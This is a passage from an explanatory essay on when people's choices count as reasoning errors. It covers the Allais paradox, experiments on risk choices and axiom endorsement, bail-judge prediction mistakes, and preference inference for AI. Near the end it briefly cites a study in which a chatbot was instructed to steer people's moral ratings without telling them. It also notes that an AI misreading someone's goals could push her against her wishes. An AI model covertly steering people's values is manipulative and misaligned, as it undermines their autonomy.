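It can also be unclear which of a person's limits a corrector should treat as fixed. In a 1986 example from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book. He could accept and write the review on time, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off. Some philosophers say that he ought to accept, because he is able to do the whole job. Others say that he ought to decline, because if he accepts, the review won't get written. A corrector can tell him that the best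 thing he could do is accept and write the review, but that he should decline if he isn't going to write it.

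## Telling a mistake from a different goal or reading

Suppose a woman can have $14 for certain or draw a ticket from a bag. Half the tickets pay $30 and half pay nothing, so the draw is worth $15 on average. She takes the $14. A corrector might tell her that she gave up an average of a dollar for no reason, but she may dislike risk, disapprove of gambling or doubt that the organizers would pay. She may also have miscounted the tickets and thought that only 40% were winners, which would make the draw worth $12. Only the miscount would be an error, and her choice alone doesn't show whether she made it.

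Agreeing on a standard doesn't settle whether she made a mistake. Expected utility theory allows for a dislike of risk, but if her utility depends on her total wealth, the risk in such a small gamble should hardly matter to her. Suppose she has $20,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, a common assumption that makes each extra dollar matter less the richer she is. The draw is then worth as much to her as a certain $14.99, because the square root of 20,000 × 20,030 is about 20,014.99. On these assumptions, she should have drawn a ticket. But the theory doesn't require her to value a prize as an addition to her total wealth. If she cares about what she wins tonight, or about how disappointed she would be to draw a blank, taking the $14 can be consistent with the same theory.

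### Where a choice can go wrong

Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, offer a way to separate these possibilities. They define a person's best choice as the solution to

max u(F(· | x, I)), over all x in X

X is the set of available options, x is one of them, and I is the information the person has. F(· | x, I) gives the probabilities of the consequences if she chooses x, and u measures how much she values facing those probabilities. Expected utility theory is a special case, but because u applies to the whole set of probabilities, she may also value certainty in ways that the independence axiom forbids.

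Each part of the formula can go wrong:

| Failure | What happens | How it could lead her to take the $14 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization | She has the wrong idea of her options or of what they lead to | She thinks that only 40% of the tickets win |
| Judgement | She pursues a goal that isn't her true one | She gives the fear of a blank ticket more weight than it has in her real values |
| Optimization | She fails to find or choose the option that best serves her goal | She would prefer the draw, but picks the first option to save effort |

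A failure doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If she miscounts the tickets and takes the $14, but would also have taken it after counting correctly, her choice is still right even though her reason for it is wrong.

Bernheim and colleagues doubt that evidence could ever prove a failure of judgement. They consider the claim that people drink too many sugary drinks because they give health too little weight. A researcher could show that the drinkers never think about their health, don't know the risks, or don't understand what diabetes would do to their lives, but these are all failures of characterization rather than judgement. If someone knows every consequence and still thinks the drinks are worth it, there is no further fact to show them. Similarly, if the woman understands the bag perfectly and still prefers $14, telling her again that the draw averages $15 gives her no new reason to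 change her mind.

This seems right for an outsider who can offer only facts. Her later regret might count as evidence, but someone would have to decide whether she now sees her goals more clearly or has changed them.

That leaves failures of characterization and optimization. A corrector can often detect the first by asking people what they think their options are. Failures of optimization are harder to find, and the mistaken choice may not be the one the corrector expects. Bernheim and colleagues imagine a person who really does dislike risk but goes by averages when the stakes are small, because arithmetic takes her less effort than consulting her feelings about risk. She would draw the ticket, and her acceptance of the bet would be the choice that needed correcting.

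They call such choices improvable rather than mistaken. A choice is improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect ability to optimize would choose differently. Every mistake is improvable, but the reverse isn't true. The shopper who asked a friend about phone contracts was right not to read them all, but a tireless adviser could have found her a better deal.

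### Three tests of the same choices

Bernheim and colleagues then checked whether three methods could pick out improvable choices, using experiments in which more than 4,000 people made more than 74,000 decisions. Economists use such methods to decide which choices reveal what people really want, so they set aside the choices a method flags and trust the rest. A false alarm is therefore worse than a miss, because it discards a choice that did reflect the person's goals.

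Many of the questions resembled the woman's choice. The main experiment had 999 participants, who chose between a certain amount and a gamble that could win $30. The chance of winning ranged from 10% to 90%, and the certain amount was always a dollar above or below the gamble's average payoff. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would take the certain amount about half the time.

Other questions divided both chances of winning by five, so the choice between $14 for certain and a 50% chance of $30 became a choice between a 20% chance of $14 and a 10% chance of $30. The independence axiom requires the same preference in both versions, but people usually become more willing to take the riskier option in the second. Economists call this the common ratio effect.

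**Checking understanding.** Before each choice, some participants had to fill in a table with the chance of drawing each colour of ticket and what it paid. They made errors in 11% of the tables for risky questions. Those who filled in the table correctly took the certain amount 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors, so misunderstanding did not explain their caution. The common ratio effect was also larger when the table was correct, at 15 percentage points, than when it contained errors, at 8.

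This method can miss errors. To find out how many, the researchers wrote risk-free versions of the questions, so that each had a right answer. Every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but participants had to work that amount out from a formula. The woman's choice would become $14 or 0.5 × $30, and anyone who wants more money should take the $15. When participants filled in the tables first, they got 11% of these questions wrong. A quarter of those errors came from people whose tables were perfect.

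They may have preferred the amount that needed no arithmetic because they didn't trust their own. The questions in the tables are about the tickets, so the answers can't show whether people doubted their arithmetic.

The tables also missed most of the contradictions in the risky questions. In 1,614 cases the same person faced a gamble twice, once against a dollar more than its average value and once against a dollar less. In 6% of these cases the person took the gamble over the larger amount and then refused it for the smaller one. If the gamble were worth $15 on average, this person would choose it over $16 but choose $14 over it. Their preferences would be circular if they also preferred $16 to $14. The tables contained no error for 75% of these reversals, though some of the reversals may have come from people who found the options about equally good.

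**Asking about confidence.** If people know when they have chosen badly, low confidence should identify choices that could be improved. Participants who hadn't yet seen the tables rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. The researchers treated ratings below 50 as a warning, which flagged 11% of the risky choices. People took the certain amount in 43% of the flagged choices and 78% of the rest. The common ratio effect was 19 points among the confident choices and reversed among the flagged ones. By this test, the woman who refuses the draw is probably fine, but the one who accepts it may need correcting.

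But people use "confident" in several ways. In a follow-up experiment, 600 people rated eight possible reasons for being less than fully confident. Four implied a possible fault in the decision, such as not understanding the options or relying on a shortcut. The other four, such as being nearly indifferent or having chosen something that might turn out badly, did not. For the risky questions, a reason that implied a possible fault was rated highest for only 22% of choices, and one that didn't for 87%, with ties counted in both figures. The most common reason was that the chosen option was risky. A person who draws a ticket and says she isn't confident often means that she may win nothing, which is true and doesn't imply that she chose badly.

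The problem remained even when people were asked more precisely how certain they were that they had made their best decision given their preferences and information. Reasons that implied no fault still got the top rating for 81% of risky choices.

People might have misunderstood the eight reasons too. Bernheim and colleagues tried to prevent this with examples and a test, which 83% passed. But if people can't reliably report why they lack confidence, that is another argument against using their confidence to diagnose mistakes.

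**Matching patterns.** The last method compares people's answers to the risky questions with their answers to the risk-free ones. If people avoid the formula even when no luck is involved, the same faulty thinking may explain why they avoid the gamble. In 2024, the economist Ryan Oprea used such a comparison to argue that theories designed to explain these attitudes to risk should play no part in judging what is good for people.

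At first the patterns matched. Participants who hadn't seen the tables chose the certain amount 76% of the time in the risky questions and its counterpart 64% of the time in the risk-free ones, where 50% would have been right. Both sets of questions showed a common ratio effect, of 17 points in the risky ones and 14 in the risk-free ones. By this test, refusing the draw looks like an error, whereas the confidence ratings suggest it isn't.

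However, many people had not noticed that the risk-free questions were risk-free. When the experiments made this clearer, the match largely disappeared:

| Share choosing the safe option, or its counterpart | Risky questions | Risk-free questions |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, no tables before choosing | 76% | 64% |
| Main experiment, tables before choosing | 74% | 55% |
| With reminders that there is no risk | 77% | 56% |
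| Questions in Oprea's format, with reminders | 76% | 53% |
| Questions in Oprea's format, people with no quiz errors | 81% | 49% |

When one amount needed no calculation, people who described a risk-free question as risky in their tables chose the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% for those who recognized that it was risk-free. If someone refuses what she believes is a gamble, her answer reflects her attitude to gambles but isn't evidence that the attitude is mistaken. Like some of the students in the Linda problem, she may have given a sensible answer to a different question.

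When other researchers made a similar criticism, Oprea replied that errors in the quiz might just identify inattentive people, who take shortcuts in every task. If so, attentive people should also have avoided gambles less often than everyone else. The last row of the table shows that they avoided gambles at least as often, so inattention is a poor explanation of their caution.

The evidence doesn't prove that refusing the draw is sensible either. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that understanding checks miss too much and that the other two methods, in their current form, raise too many false alarms. A person could describe the bag correctly, feel sure of her choice and still be using a shortcut that makes her worse off.

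### Goals and errors can trade places

To mark any answer wrong in the risk-free questions, the researchers had to assume that participants preferred $15 to $14. Hardly anyone would object to that, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system tries to infer what people want from what they do.

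They describe a person in two parts. A reward function R gives each action in each situation a score for how much she wants it. A planner p turns those goals into behaviour, and contains all her skill, biases and confusions. Together they produce her policy π, which is everything she would do in every situation:

p(R) = π

The AI can observe π, but it needs to know R to help her and p to correct her. Suppose R gives 1 to taking the $14 and 0 to drawing a ticket. The AI can also consider −R, which gives −1 to taking the $14 and 0 to drawing a ticket.

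| | Score under R | Score under −R |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $14 | 1 | −1 |
| Draw a ticket | 0 | 0 |

A perfect maximizer of R takes the $14 because it has the higher score. A perfect minimizer of −R also takes the $14, because −1 is the lower score. The woman's choice therefore fits two explanations. Either she wanted the money and took it, or she wanted to draw a ticket and did the worst thing she could, as she always does. An AI that believed the second explanation would try to help her by pushing her towards whatever she refuses.

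The two predict the same behaviour everywhere, so no further observation can tell them apart. Asking her doesn't help by itself, because her answer is just more behaviour that both predict. If she says she wanted the $14, the minimizer of −R would have said so too.

The second explanation sounds absurd, but preferring the simplest account that fits the facts does little to rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description. Adding two minus signs to a program for the first explanation, one to the planner and one to the reward function, turns it into a program for the second, so the two are almost equally simple.

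Simplicity can even favour worse explanations. One is that the woman has no goals and just follows π. Another is that she perfectly pursues the goal of doing whatever she does, so she never makes a mistake. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, and these two contain hardly anything else. A sensible explanation also has to include how much she dislikes risk, how often she miscounts and which of her choices each of these affects, so Armstrong and Mindermann expect it to be longer.

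They prove that the claims about the simple explanations hold for any reasonable programming language, meaning one in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. They argue for the claim about sensible explanations but don't prove it. Even if that claim were false, the minus signs alone would prevent us from using simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

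An AI that can't identify a person's reward function could serve her very badly. Drawing on earlier work, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does for her, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. The AI can't rule out that reward function by watching her, because every reward function fits her behaviour when paired with some planner.

### What a corrector has to assume

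People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI would need some of these assumptions too.

A common choice is to assume that people are noisily rational, which means that they usually pick better options but sometimes slip:

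P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

The number β is positive, which rules out the perfect minimizer, and a larger β means fewer slips. If the woman takes the $14 in three out of four similar choices, the AI will infer that she prefers it and that the fourth choice was a slip. But the assumption works badly for people who make the same error every time. If she always miscounts the tickets in the same way, the AI will treat the effects of her miscounting as something she wants.

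An AI could also look at how a person reached her decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which beats every hand he could have except four tens. She can call, which puts the hands to a showdown, or fold. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and there are two explanations:

- She wants to win money. She has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have four tens, so she expects to win.
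- She wants Bob to win, because she is in love with him and hopes to flatter him. She has judged from his confidence that he does have four tens, so she expects to lose.

Her goals in the two cases are opposites, and so are her beliefs about who will win. An observer could tell which explanation was right if they could see whether she estimated the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and what she did with the estimate. With a program, they could see this by reading the code, but with a person, someone would first have to establish which brain activity represents "chance of winning", and that also requires assumptions.

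In the 2026 experiments, a researcher who assumes only that people prefer more money to less, other things being equal, can count errors in the risk-free questions and notice when someone chooses a draw over $16 but $14 over the same draw. But this assumption isn't enough to tell whether the woman who refuses the draw once has made a mistake. To judge that, a corrector must either assume something stronger, such as a limit on how much a reasonable person can dislike risk, or defer to her own considered view. Nielsen and Rehbeck do the latter when they define a mistake as violating an axiom in a way the person wouldn't stand by once she understood it.

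### When the person may know more

In the experiments, the researchers knew exactly what was in the bag. Outside the laboratory, the person making the decision often knows things that her critic doesn't. Bail decisions are the best-studied example. A judge predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date if released before trial, and researchers can later compare her decisions with an algorithm's predictions. A judge who detains a defendant with a low predicted risk is in much the same position as the woman who refused a favourable bet.

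In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied bail decisions in New York City. According to *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), they found that simple machine-learning models predicted missed court dates better than judges did, and could reduce both detention and racial disparities. The 2026 paper also cites a 2022 finding by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull that differences in judges' preferences explain part of the variation in bail outcomes, with some judges consistently stricter than others with similar defendants.

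A strict judge needn't be bad at predicting. Suppose she gives a needless detention a cost of c and a missed court date a cost of 1 − c. If p is the chance that a defendant will miss court, she does best to release him when

p × (1 − c) ≤ (1 − p) × c, which simplifies to p ≤ c

A judge who considers the two outcomes equally bad has c = 0.5 and releases anyone with a risk of up to 50%. A judge who considers a missed court date four times as bad as the other outcome has c = 0.2 and releases only those with a risk of up to 20%. They will disagree about whether to release a defendant even if both know that the defendant's risk is 30%.

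Judges also see things that aren't in the court record, such as whether a defendant's family has come to support him. *Man and machine* (2026) notes that they may also respond to irrelevant signals. A critic who has only the record will find it hard to tell which a judge is responding to, because both make a judge depart from what the record suggests.

Nobody finds out what detained defendants would have done if released. The judge may have detained them because of something the record leaves out, so they might not have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

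Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, worked out when researchers can still show that a judge predicts badly. They need to assume that at least one recorded fact about a defendant can affect the judge's predictions but not her goals, because otherwise she could have a different threshold for each kind of defendant. They also need to assume some limit on how the detained defendants would have behaved if released. Without that limit, her private information could have been perfect, and every one of them might have missed court.

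Researchers therefore need two things. One is an assumption that some facts matter to the judge only as evidence. For example, she might be harsher towards one race, but care about a defendant's record of missed court dates only because it helps her predict the next one. The other is a limit on how many detained defendants could have missed court. Rambachan's test then applies to defendants who are alike in every way that might affect the judge's goals:

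highest rate of missed dates in any released group ≤ lowest upper limit for any detained group

The groups here differ only in facts that serve as evidence. To see where the limit comes from, suppose a court randomly assigns defendants with clean records to judges. A lenient judge releases 95 out of 100, and 7 of them miss court. Even if all 5 she detained would have missed court too, the total would be only 12. A strict judge gets 100 similar defendants and releases 60, of whom 2 miss court. That leaves at most 10 of the 40 she detained, or 25%, who would have missed court.

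Suppose the strict judge also releases some defendants with long records of missed court dates, and 40% of them miss court again. If she were applying one threshold correctly, everyone she released would have a risk at or below it. Their average risk would be too, so the threshold would have to be at least 40%. Everyone she detained would have a risk at or above it, so the threshold could be at most 25%. No threshold satisfies both conditions. Private information can't explain her decisions, because it would only help her sort defendants more accurately around the same threshold.

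Rambachan applied this test to New York judges from 2008 to 2013 and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic prediction mistakes. These judges responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues pooled the judges' decisions. Rambachan interprets their conclusions about mistakes as requiring that all judges have the same goals and equally good private information. Rambachan tests each judge separately and needs neither assumption.

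The result still depends on which facts researchers assume matter to the judge only as evidence. A judge who also worries about violence might detain a man with a clean attendance record because of the charge against him. If researchers assumed that she cared about the charge only as a sign that he might miss court, they could mistake her concern about violence for a bad prediction. Rambachan recommends repeating the test under different assumptions to see how flexible a judge's goals would have to be to explain her decisions.

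Rambachan also estimated the effect of replacing the judges who made these mistakes with an algorithm. When the algorithm replaced only their decisions about defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, the results were never worse than the judges' own, and a cautious measure of social welfare improved by up to 20%. When it replaced all their decisions, the same measure could fall by up to 25%, depending on how much weight the measure gave to detention and to missed court dates.

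Researchers can also test whether judges' extra knowledge helps by looking at cases in which they overrule an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of the judges it studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. Telling the remaining judges to follow the algorithm could make their decisions worse. Even for the 90%, a poor overall record doesn't show which decisions were mistaken. The strict judge in the example has gone wrong somewhere, but up to 10 of the 40 people she detained might have missed court if released, and her record alone doesn't identify them.

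## Letting people judge their own reasoning on reflection

To find prediction mistakes in bail decisions, researchers had to assume which facts a judge cared about only as evidence. They would have needed fewer assumptions if the judges could have reviewed their decisions and identified the ones they regretted. That suggests another way to define a reasoning error, as a choice that the person who made it would disown after thinking it over properly. Tversky and Kahneman relied on a similar idea when they called an answer a fallacy only if most people who gave it would accept that they had made a real error.

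The proposal is most useful when a rule's authority is in doubt. Nobody has found an argument for the independence axiom that persuades everyone, but a corrector doesn't need one if the axiom binds only the people who accept it. As in reflective equilibrium, rules and judgements have to agree, but only for the person whose reasoning is being corrected. The corrector still has to find out which rules that person accepts, and whether they still accept them after seeing how the rules conflict with their own choices.

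### The Allais paradox

At a conference in Paris in May 1952, the French economist Maurice Allais asked the American statistician Leonard Savage to make some imaginary choices. Savage was working on a version of expected utility theory that later became the standard one for choices under uncertainty. In the form that Savage published, a person draws one of 100 tickets. She chooses first between A and B, and then between C and D:

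| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Savage chose A and D, as many people do. No set of utilities fits that pair of choices. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, preferring A to B means that

U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000) + 0.89 × U($500,000)

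Subtracting 0.89 × U($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 × U($500,000) > 0.10 × U($2,500,000)

Preferring D to C means exactly the reverse.

As the table shows, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they give no reason to favour one option over the other in either pair. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. Anyone who picks A should therefore pick C. Savage called the rule behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to the independence axiom. When he thought about the tickets in this way, he still preferred A, so he switched from D to C, and in 1954 he wrote that he had corrected an error.

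Allais thought Savage had been right the first time. A makes a person rich for certain, and it can be reasonable to turn down a chance at a bigger prize to keep that certainty. C and D will both probably leave her with nothing, so she has no certainty to protect and may as well try for the larger sum.

Savage's change of mind is a single case, and he had a theory to defend. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would also change their minds. They gave 29 people imaginary choices of this kind, then showed each person an argument against what they had chosen. People who had broken the sure-thing principle read Savage's reasoning, and people who had obeyed it read Allais's. Everyone then chose again, and breaking the principle was still the most common pattern.

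Twenty-nine people making imaginary choices can't settle much. The economists Humphrey and Kruse repeated the test in 2024 with 147 people and real money:

| First choices | Argument they read | Switched sides |
|---|---|---|
| 87 obeyed the principle | Allais's | 33 (38%) |
| 60 broke the principle | Savage's | 32 (53%) |

The two movements cancelled out, so the share of people who broke the principle stayed at about 41%. But the violations shifted toward Allais's choices. At first, about as many people made Allais's choices as made the opposite ones, B and C. Afterwards, 50 people made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones.

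### Asking people to choose the rules first

In both of these experiments the researchers supplied the argument, so some people may have changed their answers to please them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people to commit themselves to rules before they saw any lotteries. Their participants were 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who went through three stages:

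1. Choosing rules. Participants saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries. They could let the rule make a later choice for them or make that choice themselves. Under transitivity, someone who had picked A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C.
2. Choosing lotteries. They answered 33 questions, many of them taken from earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules.
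3. Reconciliation. When someone's choices broke a rule she had selected, she saw the two side by side, with a note that the rule would have chosen differently. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

One randomly selected decision determined what each person earned, so it paid to answer every question honestly.

Transitivity and independence were two of the six rules. The others were:

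- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if she picks A from A, B and C, she also picks A when only A and B are available.
- Dominance: if A gives a better chance than B of winning more than any given amount, she picks A.
- Branch independence: if two gambles share a possible result, replacing it with a different shared result doesn't change which gamble she prefers. Allais's choices break this rule, because the gambles differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay.
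- Consistency: if she picks A over B once, she always does.

For example, a participant might choose a 20% chance of $10 over a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7. Without the $7 option, she might choose the 40% chance of $6. Nobody would want a 20% chance of $7 when the same chance of $10 is available, so it's strange that removing it would change her choice. If she had selected the first rule in the list, the reconciliation screen would show her the conflict.

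People might agree to any rule a researcher showed them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as "if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers C to A". Participants selected the real rules about 85% of the time and the opposites about 10% of the time. Wanting to follow a rule didn't help them follow it. They broke the rules they had selected 30% of the time, and the ones they hadn't selected 24% of the time.

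| Rule in conflict with choices | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Branch independence | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 20% | 35% | 33% |

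In the few remaining cases, people made other changes, some of which left them still in conflict.

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret a revision as an admission that the original decision was a mistake. When people resolved a conflict between their lottery choices and a real rule, they changed their choices 79% of the time and dropped the rule the rest of the time. When the conflict was with the opposite of a real rule, they changed their choices only 36% of the time. One participant said the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose".

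The conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Some participants may have been tired. In a version of the experiment that produced more conflicts, people left 33% of them unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Other participants may have thought that a good general rule can have exceptions.

A follow-up with 500 people online gave little support to independence, the most disputed of the six axioms. When participants' lottery choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices in 31% of cases, and they did so at the same rate when their choices conflicted with its opposite. People who change their choices to fit an absurd rule are probably just trying to make their answers consistent. The participants also took a set of short puzzles designed to tempt people into a wrong first answer. Those with below-average scores were about twice as likely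 to change their lottery choices as to drop the independence axiom (36% against 17%). Those with above-average scores did each about equally often (27% and 30%). If careful thought led people to accept independence, the higher scorers should have sided with it more often than the lower scorers did.

### The replications disagree

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original data separately for each rule to see whether people changed their lotteries to fit the real rule more often than to fit its opposite. In the laboratory data, people did so for transitivity and for irrelevant alternatives, but not reliably for the other four rules.

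The lack of a difference means more for some rules than for others. For consistency, the comparison uses only seven conflicts with the opposite rule, because so few people had selected that rule. People changed their lotteries in 79% of the conflicts with consistency itself, so it would be wrong to conclude that they didn't care about it. There is more data on independence, including the online follow-up, and for that rule the difference does seem to be small or absent.

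Bayle and colleagues tested only the rule about irrelevant alternatives in a new online experiment with 451 people. People who had selected and broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations by changing their lottery choices, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. This confirms the direction of the original result, but the figure for the real rule was 71% in the original laboratory experiment. In the new sample, 51% of participants had also selected the opposite rule, which would give them the option they had just passed over, so many of them can't have understood what they were agreeing to.

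A third team suspected that the original design had favoured the rules. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, removed the absurd opposites, which may have made the real rules look more sensible than they would have done alone. They called the rules "choice assistants" and let everyone reconsider every choice, including people who had never selected a rule. They also picked lotteries that give people a reason to break the rules, namely the wish to avoid regret:

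| | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Y | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Z | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Suppose someone is choosing between pairs of lotteries. She picks Y over X, because with X she might get €5 when she could have had €14. She picks Z over Y, because with Y she might get €3 when she could have had €9. But she picks X over Z, because with Z she would have a 40% chance of missing out on €24. Her preferences are circular. In a 1991 experiment with similar lotteries, 21 out of 100 people chose this way. Someone might use a money pump to exploit them, but they would be able to explain each choice.

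Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changing her choices to fit it. They called it intentional if she went on breaking the rule and ended up not endorsing it. Among 237 participants, about 70% of the violations that fell into either group were intentional. The result depends heavily on whom the researchers count:

| Share of these violations that were intentional | All participants | Only those who selected the rule at the start |
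|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

Consistency has a slightly different meaning here: treating two lotteries alike if they offer the same chances of the same prizes.

Nielsen and Rehbeck counted only people who had selected the rule, which leaves out anyone who rejected it from the start. But "intentional" is too strong a word for some of the people Herweg and colleagues added. A woman who declines a choice assistant's help may just want to make her own decisions. If she then gets bored and changes nothing, they still count her as having broken the rule on purpose. The true share of deliberate violations probably lies somewhere between the two columns.

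The two teams also disagree about transitivity, and the choice of lotteries may explain why. Bayle and colleagues point out that in two of the three sets Nielsen and Rehbeck used to test it, one option was clearly better than the others, so anyone who chose in a circle was probably not paying attention. People readily correct such slips, but they are less willing to give up a choice they made for a reason, even if it breaks the same rule. A corrector therefore can't settle once and for all whether people accept transitivity, and has to ask in each case.

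### Do people reject the rule or miss the violation?

A person who keeps breaking a rule after someone has pointed it out may reject the rule or may not see that she is breaking it. Bayle and colleagues interpret the evidence on the independence axiom as showing that people reject it, but they also suggest that people struggle to recognize violations of any rule that involves combining probabilities.

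Failing to see the violation better explains why people broke dominance. In the original experiment, 90% of people selected this rule, more than any other, and it's hard to imagine why anyone would object to a better chance of more money. Yet 85% of those who selected it broke it at least once. Herweg and colleagues showed 112 further people a different set of lotteries in the same plain format, and nobody broke the rule. The earlier lotteries had encouraged people to compare the options line by line, which made the worse one look better, whereas the dominant option was easy to see in the new set.

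Independence is different, because some people seem to understand the principle well enough and still prefer to keep choices that violate it. Humphrey and Kruse's participants read an explanation of how the sure-thing principle applied to the choices they had just made. Most of those who had made the opposite choices to Allais's, a pattern nobody defends, then accepted Savage's argument. Fewer than half of those who had made Allais's choices did. If people had rejected the argument only because they couldn't follow it, the two groups should have rejected it equally often.

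So a refusal to revise is good evidence only if the person understands what she is refusing. A corrector could check this by asking her to apply the rule to a new case before asking whether she wants to follow it.

It also helps if she can see which of her commitments conflict. At CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, Chao Zhang and Abe Davis of Cornell University presented a tool for this. According to CHI 2026 map's *Interactive Explainable Ranking*, a review of their paper, users rank a set of options and separately say which criteria matter and how much. Unlike earlier tools, this one allows the ranking and the criteria to disagree, and it shows the user where they do.

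Suppose a teacher decides that originality should count for 70% of a project's grade and execution for 30%. She ranks Ann's project above Ben's:

| | Originality | Execution | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 9 | 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.9 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 = 7.1 |

By her own criteria, Ben's project should come first. She may decide that she ranked the projects wrongly, or that execution deserves a 40% weight, which would put Ann ahead by 7.2 to 6.8. She may also notice that she had been giving credit for clear writing without listing it as a criterion.

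Zhang and Davis compared their tool with a traditional one, partly to see whether it made people's rankings more consistent. They found statistically significant differences but don't consider them conclusive, because few people took part. They also tried the tool for ranking short films and grading student projects. An AI can suggest a starting order, but the user has to check each placement. The grading trial didn't use the AI features because of privacy rules.

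Consistency alone wouldn't show that the teacher had judged better. If she ranked Ann first because she likes her, she could adjust the weights until they also put Ann first. The tool would then have helped her justify her bias instead of noticing it.

### From actual to idealized judgement

Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions lasted about an hour, and some participants were tired by the end. Someone who defends a choice after a few minutes might change their mind after a week of thought, or after learning one more fact. Many philosophers have therefore appealed to idealized judgement, which is what a person would conclude with fuller information, better reasoning and enough time.

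Ideal-adviser theories apply this idea to what is good for someone. In 1986, Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk because it is familiar. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk will make him feel worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this and reasoned without mistakes would want the real Lonnie to drink clear liquids. On Railton's view, clear liquids are therefore good for Lonnie, even though he doesn't want them yet.

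The theory's standard is what the better-informed Lonnie would want for the real Lonnie, which can differ from what he would want for himself. Similarly, the best move for a chess program can be bad advice for a club player.

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of very powerful AI, extended the idea to all of humanity. He proposed that such an AI should aim at what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. For example, a man might ask for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. If an AI followed his request and gave him box A, he wouldn't get the diamond he wanted.

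"Coherent" means that the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky also named some ways the extrapolation could go wrong. "Spread" is his term for results that the AI can't predict or that come out differently each time. "Distance" measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Nobody has worked out how to carry out the extrapolation, but both terms help us decide whether idealized judgement could serve as a standard.

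### Would reflection always end in the same place?

Someone who chose A and D and also accepts the sure-thing principle has to give something up. Savage gave up D. He could have resolved the conflict just as well by giving up A, or by deciding, with Allais, that the principle doesn't apply when certainty is at stake. Any of these changes would have made his views consistent, so this conflict would have given him no reason to revise them further.

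The conclusion a person reaches on reflection may depend on which arguments she hears. In Humphrey and Kruse's experiment, some people moved towards Savage's view after reading his argument, and others moved towards Allais's after reading his. Whoever chooses the arguments therefore has a lot of influence. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had instructions to steer people's ratings without telling people to change them. If different arguments would lead the same person to opposite conclusions, there may be no fact about what she would think "on reflection".

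Defenders can answer that a person's choice is an error only if she would disown it whatever order she heard the arguments in. Yudkowsky would treat spread, or variation in the results, in the same way, because it leaves the AI with no clear wish to act on. The answer seems right, but it limits which choices a corrector can call errors. Choosing a dominated lottery would probably still count as one, but for many people choosing A and D might not. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Kruse found that people who read both arguments were about as likely to switch as people who read only the argument against their choice. That doesn't test the effect of order, but it is encouraging because it suggests that people weren't simply obeying the last thing they had read.

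### Why listen to a stranger?

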